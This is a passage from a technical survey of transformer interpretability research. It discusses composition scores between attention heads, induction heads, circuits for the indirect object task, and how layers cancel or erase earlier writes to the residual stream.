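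Hewitt also doubts that it helps to say that each layer reads linearly. Starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function linear, and saying that a layer ignores everything outside its read subspace tells us nothing if that subspace is the whole stream. The second objection is fair for most MLP layers, which have more neurons than the stream has dimensions, but it does not apply to single heads. A head in GPT-2 small reads at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions through each of its three inputs, and anything written in the remaining 704 can affect that input only through the normalisation scale.

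Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in useful ways, but he thinks researchers have to establish this experimentally for each method rather than infer it from the architecture. Def-use chains have a similar limit. The chain from line 1 to line 3 in the earlier program shows where an operand came from, but not what a larger program would do if line 1 loaded a different number, because the new value might send control down another branch. Finding that out requires running the program again with the new value, and the same is true of a transformer.

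## Composition scores between attention heads

GPT-2 small has 28,512 links between attention heads, and the virtual weight for each link is a matrix with 589,824 entries. To find which links matter, an analyst needs a single number for each. Elhage and colleagues proposed one in 2021, now known as the composition score.

A head reads the stream through its query, key and value weights, so an earlier head can affect it through Q-, K- or V-composition. We write OV₁ for the OV matrix of head 1, in an early layer, and QK₂ and OV₂ for the matrices of head 2, in a later layer. Head 1 has added OV₁y to some token's stream, where y is the blend of stream vectors that head 1 attended to. Head 2 scores each pair of destination token i and source token j by xᵢᵀ QK₂ xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' stream vectors.

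- If head 1 wrote to the source token, the score contains the term xᵢᵀ (QK₂ OV₁) y. This is K-composition.
- If head 1 wrote to the destination token, the score contains yᵀ (OV₁ᵀ QK₂) xⱼ. This is Q-composition.
- If head 2 attends to a token that head 1 wrote to, part of what it moves is (OV₂ OV₁) y. This is V-composition.

Each bracket is a virtual weight. The composition score compares its size with the sizes of the two matrices in it:

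| Type | What the earlier write affects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q | where head 2 attends, through the query | ‖QK₂ᵀ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖) |
| K | where head 2 attends, through the key | ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖) |
| V | what head 2 moves | ‖OV₂ OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ ‖OV₁‖) |

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 if head 2 cannot read anything that head 1 writes.

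The comparison between an attention pattern and a computed address such as [rdi+rsi] extends to the three types of composition. Q- and K-composition resemble definitions of the address registers, which can change which cell an instruction loads. V-composition resembles a definition of the cell itself.

Two heads linked by V-composition behave like two copy instructions in a row, which a compiler can replace with one. Together they form a "virtual attention head" with the attention pattern A₂A₁ and the OV matrix OV₂OV₁. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can fetch information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two tokens back, possibly because virtual heads already serve that purpose. Q- and K-composition can't be combined into one head this way, because they act through the softmax function.

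### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a two-layer model without MLP layers. They saw only one strong pattern, which was K-composition between a single head in the first layer and several heads in the second. The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, continue sequences that have appeared before.

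Suppose a text contains "green door" and later "green" again. The model predicts "door" in three steps:

1. At "door", the previous-token head attends to "green" and adds information about it to the stream of "door".
2. At the second "green", an induction head computes a query from "green". The key at "door" includes what the previous-token head wrote there, so query and key match, and the induction head attends to "door".
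3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "door" and raises its score as the next token.

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and does nothing.

Someone who looked only at attention patterns would see that the induction head attends to "door" but not why. It does so because of what the previous-token head wrote, which reaches the induction head only through its keys. A reverse engineer who followed the data in a program but ignored the address registers would make a similar mistake.

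This mechanism works only if the product QK₂OV₁ gives a high score when two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues tested this with eigenvalues. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has as many negative as positive. The eigenvalues were strongly positive for every induction head, and so were those of the matrices that copy the attended token to the output. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by their K-composition, but the composition score measures only the size of a product, so a high score gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

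V-composition seemed to matter little in this model. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rerunning the model several times with its attention patterns held fixed. In the first rerun, they stored the heads' outputs but kept them out of the stream, so every head read only the embeddings. In each later rerun, they added the outputs stored from the previous rerun to the stream in place of the new ones, which they stored for the next. Each rerun adds paths that pass through one more head than before, and the change in loss shows how much those paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little, though Elhage and colleagues thought they might matter more in larger models.

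The original diagram also showed almost no composition apart from the induction heads, partly because of a mistake in the calculation. Each K-composition score involves four weight matrices, multiplied in the order W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V. To save time, the software moved W_Qᵀ from the front of the product to the back, or made a similar change. This preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, suppose A deletes the second coordinate of a vector, and B moves the second coordinate into the first and deletes the rest. Applying B and then A moves the second coordinate into the first, which gives a norm of 1, but applying A first always gives zero.

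With W_Qᵀ at the end, the product is large only if the later head's queries also use the directions that the earlier head copies. Induction heads meet this condition because they compare the current token with a copied one. The bug therefore highlighted them and filtered out other links, which partly explains why the original diagram looked unusually clean. In the corrected diagram, the link from the previous-token head is as important as before, but the model has more composition overall, mainly because two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

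### What counts as a high score

Two heads with random weights have a nonzero composition score because their subspaces overlap by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. The size of this baseline, and what it can hide, are easiest to see with the singular value decomposition (SVD).

The SVD expresses a matrix as a sum of terms called slices. Each slice reads the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it along another direction. The read directions of a matrix's slices are mutually perpendicular, and so are the write directions. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV and QK matrices have 64 slices each, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

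Suppose all singular values equal 1. Each matrix has a Frobenius norm of √64 = 8, so the denominator of the composition score is 64. The squared numerator is the sum of squared cosines between each of the 64 directions that head 1 writes and each of the 64 directions that head 2 reads. For random directions in 768 dimensions, a squared cosine averages 1/768, so the sum is about 64²/768 = 5.33, and the score is √5.33 / 64 = 0.036, or 1/√768.

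If the two heads share exactly one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the numerator is 1 and the score is 1/64 = 0.016, less than half the score of two random heads. Subtracting the baseline would then give a negative number for a pair of heads with a perfect one-dimensional connection. The heads would need to share more than five directions to score above chance.

The link becomes visible when only one slice of head 1 is scored against the whole of head 2. The slice has a norm of 1, so the denominator falls to 8 and the score rises to 1/8 = 0.125, above the chance level, which is still 0.036 for a single slice.

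| Heads with equal singular values | Whole head 1 with head 2 | One slice of head 1 with head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| One shared direction, the rest perpendicular | 0.016 | 0.125 (shared slice) |
| All 64 directions shared | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last row shows that two such heads can't score above 0.125 even if head 2 reads everything head 1 writes. Dividing by the largest numerator that the singular values allow would raise the maximum to 1. But this would multiply the first two entries in the whole-head column by the same factor, so the pair with one shared direction would still score below chance.

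Elhage and colleagues found that most pairs of heads in their model had much less composition than random matrices, which suggests that heads mostly read and write in different subspaces. A pair of trained heads may well have a low overall score and still communicate through a narrow channel.

### The indirect object task

To test whether composition scores pick out real links, researchers need a model in which experiments have already identified some of the links. The usual example is GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

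Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads using path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another with the value from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. The heads have several roles. In the head names below, the layer number comes first and the head number second, both counted from zero.

- Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and so detect the repetition. Induction heads help with this, using information from previous-token heads such as 4.11.
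- Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information to the last token, where it marks "John" as the name to avoid.
- Name mover heads, such as 9.9, attend from the last token to one of the names and copy it to the output. The inhibition heads' signal enters their queries and shifts their attention from "John" to "Mary".

The task includes all three types of composition. Duplicate-token heads affect the values of inhibition heads, inhibition heads affect the queries of name movers, and previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads.

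### Splitting heads into slices

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested one link for each type of composition. Whole-head composition scores were mostly noise, and heads with a known link did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen heads.

They then split the writing heads into slices with the SVD. The clearest case was head 8.6, where one of the 64 slices had a composition score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for the head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant slice each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two slices that stood out in its link to the inhibition heads.

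Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these slices by deleting them one at a time, setting each slice's singular value to zero. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring slice of an inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, though deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect on its own. These drops are modest, but each deletion removed only one slice of one head and left the other inhibition heads intact.

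The opposite experiment gave a larger effect. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the top-scoring slice in each inhibition head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four of the 256 slices preserved nearly half the score. When they instead kept the slice with the largest singular value in each head, the score fell to 0.04. The direction a head writes most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one a particular later head reads.

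They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with vectors of different lengths along its top slice's writing direction. Vectors pointing one way moved the name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and vectors pointing the other way moved it away from the second, whatever the names were. The slice seems to encode a name's position in the list rather than the name itself.

These experiments can mislead, because forcing a vector into a subspace may affect the output through a route the model does not normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the inhibition signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. On average, this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, and it changed the model's answer in 35% of cases. Swapping along a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The slices come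 close to that without optimisation, which is good evidence that they carry most of the signal.

No slice stood out in the third link, the K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. Splitting heads into slices therefore helped with two of the three types of composition in this model, but not with the link that researchers first found in 2021 using the whole-head score.

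Slice scores can also suggest links that nobody has tested, but they don't show what those links do. When Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for other heads that write to the queries or keys of 9.9, head 8.3 scored highest. It attends to words that could come next, such as "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". Yet deleting its top slice changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, and adding large multiples of the slice's output to the stream shifted the attention of 9.9 inconsistently.

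They found a similar single-slice link between an inhibition head and a name mover in Pythia-160m. They could not calculate Q- and K-composition scores for many newer models, because these models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The QK matrix applied to two tokens' stream vectors therefore varies with the distance between the tokens, so the head has no single matrix to put into the formula.

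### Comparing subspaces

Slices solve the problem of narrow channels, but the score has other weaknesses. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, raise three objections:

- The Frobenius norm measures the average size of a matrix's output if inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. A model's real inputs are not spread out like this. A few directions with large singular values can also dominate the score, even if the heads hardly overlap otherwise.
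- The score can change when the virtual weight does not. If one stretches the stream along some direction and shrinks the reading weights to compensate, the product of the two matrices stays the same, but their separate norms change.
- The norms of QK and OV matrices differ widely between layers. Standard preprocessing, which simplifies a model's weights without changing its output, also alters the scores considerably.

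Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only the subspaces. It looks for the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. It then looks for the next closest pair at right angles to those already found, and so on until it has 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

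If two heads share k directions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK equals k, so one can read it as a number of shared dimensions. For random subspaces its mean is 64²/768 = 5.33, the same value that appeared in the chance level of the composition score. When all singular values are equal, PK = (64 × composition score)².

For Q-composition, the projection kernel compares the subspace that head 1 writes to with the subspace that head 2's query weights read from. The composition score uses the QK and OV matrices, so it also includes head 2's key weights and head 1's value weights, which don't affect whether head 2's queries can read what head 1 writes.

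Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures on all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The measures rank pairs similarly overall, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlation ranges from −0.25 to 0.19, so which links rank as the strongest depends on the measure.

To find out which ranking is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads with roles such as name mover or induction head, most of them known from the indirect object task. Going down each ranking, they recorded precision (the share of heads so far that had a label) and recall (the share of labelled heads found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

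| Measure | Query links | Key links | Value links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score without the extra matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The composition score averages 0.265, barely better than chance, and is clearly better than chance only for key links. Leaving out the extra matrices raises the average to 0.303, and also ignoring the sizes of the weights raises it to 0.395. For value links, however, the projection kernel scores only 0.289, well below the two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity in the last two rows. Only one of the kernel's top 20 value links joins two labelled heads.

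This test checks only whether the heads in a highly ranked pair have labels, not whether the link between them is real. A measure could therefore score well by pairing labelled heads that don't interact. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that it could also score badly by finding real links unrelated to the indirect object task.

The projection kernel (PK) also misses links that path patching had established. Its top 30 links of each type include none from duplicate-token or induction heads to the keys of inhibition heads. Its top 20 value links omit the one from duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads, which Merullo and colleagues found in two slices of head 3.0. This is expected because the projection kernel removes the influence of large singular values but still adds up the overlap across the whole head. A pair of heads that share only two directions has a PK of 2, well below the random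 mean of 5.33.

The random baseline gives only limited help in spotting such links, because trained heads are not random subspaces with a few shared directions added. Under Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula, the PK of random subspaces has a standard deviation of 0.11, and adding one shared direction to two otherwise random heads would raise their PK from 5.33 to about 6.17, almost eight standard deviations. But in trained heads, even the pairing of weights whose PK values come closest to the random distribution has a noticeably different spread, so Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the formula as a significance test.

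Using the measure, they did find one head that earlier work on the task had not singled out. Head 4.7 overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads, and its value weights overlap strongly with the outputs of many earlier ones. It attends mostly to the token it is writing to, so it mostly reads from and writes to the same token's stream. It is still unclear what the model uses this head for.

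### Weighing links on actual inputs

All these measures depend only on weights, as a static analysis of a binary depends only on its code, so neither shows which links a particular run uses. One can also run the model on a prompt and measure how much each earlier write contributes to a later read, but on its own this rules out few links. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write something into each later head's query or key subspace.

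Franco and Crovella split the reading head's QK matrix into 64 slices, so the attention score for two tokens is a sum of 64 terms, one for each slice. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer remain, and often only two or three. They then count only what earlier heads write along the directions that the remaining slices read. For name movers 9.9 and 10.0, the unfiltered contributions were high for many heads and did not show the known links. After filtering, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both.

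Which slices matter depends on the input. Head 8.6 consistently uses about six when it attends strongly to one token, and a completely different set when it does not. A composition score can't show this because it is the same for every input. The number of slices also varies with the head's function. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, presumably because recognising a repeated token means comparing everything about it. An induction head also has to match tokens, which may explain why Merullo and colleagues found no dominant slice in its K-composition. This would also fit with the whole-head score working best on key links, since a signal spread over many slices is easier to see in a sum over all of them.

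Franco and Crovella checked the links by removing the signal from the stream or adding it a second time. Removing it usually made the model worse at the task, and doubling it usually made the model better. The changes typically altered the length of the stream vector by less than 1%, so they are unlikely to have simply disrupted the model.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a more recent method from the same group that traces links for each prompt separately. Each candidate link combines one earlier component with one slice of the reading head. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the head's attention to a given token. It then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until that attention falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become the links. Repeating this for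 each earlier head gives a graph for the whole prompt from a single run of the model. ACC++ also works with rotary embeddings, because it applies the rotations to the stream vectors, which keeps one QK matrix per head.

On the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph has 215 links, compared with 7,086 for the group's previous method. Most links use a single slice. The graphs also differ between prompts that test the same ability. In GPT-2 small they depend on which name comes first, and in Pythia-160m they depend on small changes in wording. A list of links averaged over many prompts may therefore describe a mixture of mechanisms, and a single prompt may not use all of the links.

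*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses a method called UNPACK, which holds the attention patterns and neuron activations at their values from an actual run. It starts from the predicted token's score and works backward through the model, dividing credit for the score among the components that contributed to it. At each attention head, it splits the credit equally between the query, key and value inputs, then divides each share among the earlier components that wrote to that input.

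On 100 indirect object prompts, this method recovered the known links and the right type of composition. Among the attention heads feeding the name movers' queries, inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 and appeared in every case. For the name movers' keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48% of cases. Duplicate-token heads ranked first among the inputs to the inhibition heads' values. Previous-token heads had a median rank of 3 for the induction heads' keys, the link in which Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant slice.

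Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler score for the direct link between two components, this time in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For attention, the score measures how much the effect of an earlier component's write on a head's attention scores varies across source tokens. Only the variation matters, because softmax gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. They then removed individual components' writes from the inputs of all later attention layers or all later MLP layers. Within each layer, removing components with higher total scores tended to cause more damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96.

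Even so, a large contribution doesn't always mean a component matters for the task. The rankings for the indirect object task leave out heads in layer 0, because components there receive a lot of credit on almost any prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the original prompts with similar ones that repeat no name. In layers 2 to 6, the components known from path patching appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the new prompts, while those in layer 0 appeared about equally often on both sets. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 supplies something close to a constant, which later heads read whether or not a name is repeated.

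## How written information is cancelled

In the earlier example, a reader along the first coordinate received 3 from neuron A and 1.2 from neuron B. If a third neuron, D, adds −3·(1, 0, 0, 0) before the reader runs, the stream changes from (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and the reader receives 1.2, as if A had written nothing.

An analyst who lists the links to the reader still finds +3 from A and −3 from D. In a binary, an instruction that overwrote A's value would kill the definition, and the list would show no link from A to the reader. The single instruction most like D is a subtraction. Analysts can ignore the inputs of `sub eax, eax`, as they do when a program XORs a register with itself. With D, they have to notice that two entries among many thousands add up to zero, which may happen only on some inputs.

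D's input must also measure how much A wrote. If D read the first coordinate alone, it would receive 4.2 and remove B's share as well. As in the earlier example, D can isolate A's 3 by reading along (1, −0.75, 0, 0), then multiply it by its output weights, (−1, 0, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between D's input and output weights is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions.

Real cancellation is rarely this exact, and it can depend on the input:

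| | D inactive | D writes −2.7 | D writes −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Read from B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Read from D | 0 | −2.7 | −3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The closest case in software is a weak update, where the analyst can't determine which address a write goes to and so keeps both the old and the new definition. In any given run, though, the write either replaces a cell's contents or leaves them alone. D, by contrast, can leave a tenth of A's value in place even if the analyst knows every number in the run. A KILL set for a transformer would therefore need a fraction for each write, and the fraction would change with the input. It would also depend on which component was reading, because if D's output pointed in a slightly different direction from A's, some components would receive more of the remainder than others.

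### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues saw the first hints of cancellation in 2021. They suspected that some components do "memory management", clearing out what earlier ones wrote, because many neurons and heads share each dimension of the stream. Some MLP neurons had input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, like D's. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. Ignoring normalisation, if v is an eigenvector of such a matrix with eigenvalue −1, a head that attends only to its own token removes v from the stream by adding −v. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these components might delete information only under certain conditions.

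Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case. They define erasure as a sequence of three steps. One component writes to the stream, later components use what it wrote, and then an erasing component reads it and writes an approximate negative. To measure how much of a write b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

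PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

In the example, D's output has a projection ratio of −1 onto A's, so it cancels A's output completely. The ratio for the whole stream shows this less clearly because B's write partly overlaps with A's. It falls from 1.4 to 0.4 when D writes, rather than from 1 to 0.

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. On 300 samples of its training data, the output of head 0.2 stayed in the stream almost unchanged through the first two layers, with a projection ratio near 1. The attention heads of layer 2 then reduced this ratio to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output.

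Two components can write opposite vectors without either depending on the other, so Janiak and colleagues tested for a causal link. They subtracted head 0.2's output from the value inputs of the six erasing heads but otherwise left it in the residual stream. The projection ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on these heads reading head 0.2's output through their value inputs (V-composition).

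This matters for direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a component's output by the output matrix to find how much it raises or lowers each token's score. The method skips the layers in between, so it assumes that a write survives to the end. Janiak and colleagues applied it to the model's two most likely next tokens. They compared the apparent contribution of head 0.2 with the apparent contribution of the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that depends on head 0.2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

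Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution gives a misleading answer. In one, the model predicts "bottom" after a phrase about the top or the bottom of a cupboard. According to the method, head 0.2 raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's attribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head can't be using the cupboard sentence to choose the word. The same replacement sharply changed the results for four other heads with high attributions.

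Head 0.2 therefore seems to push the stream towards certain tokens by a similar amount regardless of the text. Janiak and colleagues did not identify any component that uses the head's output before layer 2, so the middle step of their definition remains an assumption. The study covers only one head in one small model.

### Self-repair

Cancellation also complicates ablation, in which researchers remove a component's output and see what changes. In the example, if D computes its output from A's write, removing A also stops D from writing −3, and the reader still receives 1.2. If D's output doesn't depend on A, D still writes −3 and the reader receives −1.8.

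Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair. Its size varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

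Erasure partly explains why removing a head can lower a token's score by less than the head added to it. Suppose a head adds x to the score and a later neuron that depends on the head adds −0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they require that the head's write cause the neuron's, because a third component could cause both. They found that a few neurons often account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head 30.8 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160m, any given neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on at most 16% of tokens.

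The final normalisation step accounts for another part of self-repair, without any component cancelling anything. Removing a head usually shortens the stream vector, so this step divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

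They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied the part of their activation that distinguishes true from false. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution E of each later neuron or singular direction to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

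E(λ) = own + γλ

Most of the measured responses were close to straight lines, whereas the response of a component that switches on only when the signal disappears would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at intermediate doses, depending on the model. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means they oppose the core neurons in normal operation too. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights. One in Gemma-2-9B lowered the correct answer's margin by 2.1 in the unmodified model and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers reversed the core signal.

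On this account, an ablation removes the signal that the counterweight was already responding to, rather than triggering a repair, just as removing A silences D. The size of the slope also correlated with how well the later direction's input weights matched the core neuron's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). An analyst could therefore use virtual weights to find many candidate counterweights before removing anything.

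The share of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues only tested directions that write words related to truth and falsehood. In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This may be lower than Rushing and Nanda's 30% because changing one signal in one or two neurons alters the length of the stream much less than replacing a whole head's output.

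### Cancellation between neighbouring layers

Cancellation also appears in the combined output of whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not cancel on average. The pattern was absent early in training and grew later. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, some layers wrote in its direction instead.

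One hypothesis is that each layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. At the last token of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. This idea was not tested directly. The main support for it is that the next layer treats different directions differently. Among the 50 directions that carry most of the previous layer's output, many had an eigenvalue near −1, which means full reversal, while others had positive eigenvalues, which means they were strengthened.

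Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective cause of cancellation in the gated neurons of recent models. Each neuron takes two readings, using separate sets of input weights. It passes the first, the gate reading, through an activation function, multiplies the result by the second reading, and writes the product along its output weights. SiLU, a common activation function, maps a gate reading of 1 to 0.73 and a gate reading of −1 to −0.27 rather than zero. Suppose a neuron's second input weights and its output weights both point along u, and its second reading is 3. It adds 2.19·u when the gate reading is 1 and subtracts 0.81·u when the gate reading is −1.

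The second case is more common. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed (had a reading of zero or less) at any token. Most neurons in the middle layers had aligned weights of this kind. Together, the neurons subtracted 15% to 46% of an average direction at each layer, although they strengthened between a fifth and a third of directions. Looking for a negative cosine between input and output weights, the sign that Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021, would miss these neurons completely. This test works better for models without gates, such as Pythia-160m, where Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced the effect to active neurons with opposed weights.

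Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that in all ten models, an MLP layer opposed the previous layer's output at another token at least as strongly as the output it had received at its own token. If layers selectively cancelled specific outputs, they should oppose the output they received more strongly. The 50 main directions of another token's output also showed the same split into reversed and strengthened directions, so the split is not evidence of selection.

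They then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the activation function. The average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 in a copy trained on the same text without the change. Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result. The altered Qwen model's loss was 0.165 higher, so the negative part was useful to the model as trained, though not necessarily because of the cancellation. These results make a general shrinking of the input the better explanation for most of the cancellation between adjacent layers. However, they are averages over directions, so they don't rule out the possibility that layers reject particular features.

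Individual neurons may still be specialised for removal. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. In every model, the median cosine was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones. They suggest that early neurons enrich the representation of concepts, while some late neurons sharpen the prediction by removing alternatives. Dam and Gopalakrishnan summarise a later study in which Gerstner and colleagues found that "weakening neurons", those with opposed input and output weights, have a strong effect when their gate readings are negative. By the arithmetic above, these neurons then add to what they read, so their weights alone don't show whether they erase.

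### Massive activations

The clearest case of a model writing a value once, keeping it and later removing it involves a few very large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values as high as 2,622 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. These massive activations appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They differ from the outlier coordinates described earlier, which are large at many tokens, and the two groups do not overlap in this model.

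In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values left its perplexity on one test set unchanged at 5.47. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the input, so they work like constants in a program. Many attention heads also attend mostly to the tokens that hold them.

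*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values begin and end, counting each attention or MLP layer as one block. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 writes them, and block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the same coordinates. Other models spread the removal over several blocks. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, uses four of its last seven. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that, across several model families, the values first emerge in one layer and then pass through later layers largely unchanged.

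This comes closer to a register's definition and kill than anything else in the stream, since the location is fixed and both writes are easy to find. But the removal frees only two coordinates at one or two tokens, and hardly any layers remain to reuse them. It more likely helps by restoring the stream's scale. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a single value of 2,622 makes the root mean square at least 41. If that value remained, normalisation would divide every other value at that token by at least 41 just before the model predicts the next token.

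Giving a model a stream that its layers can erase does not seem to make massive activations unnecessary. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a design with two streams, a scratchpad that layers can erase and a record that they can only add to, and the massive activations returned.

### Freeing space or correcting a prediction

A component may cancel an earlier write because later components need the space, or because the write favours the wrong answer. Both kinds of cancellation produce a negative projection ratio and can cause self-repair. An analyst deciding what to include in a program-like description of the model needs to separate them, because the first only manages space, like a compiler reusing a register, while the second is part of the computation.

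Blocking the cancellation can test whether it frees space or corrects a prediction. If it frees space, later components should write something else along the same directions, so blocking it should leave components that read those directions with a mixture of old and new information. The resulting errors should affect information unrelated to the original write. If the cancellation corrects a prediction, blocking it should mainly raise the score of the token that the original write favoured.

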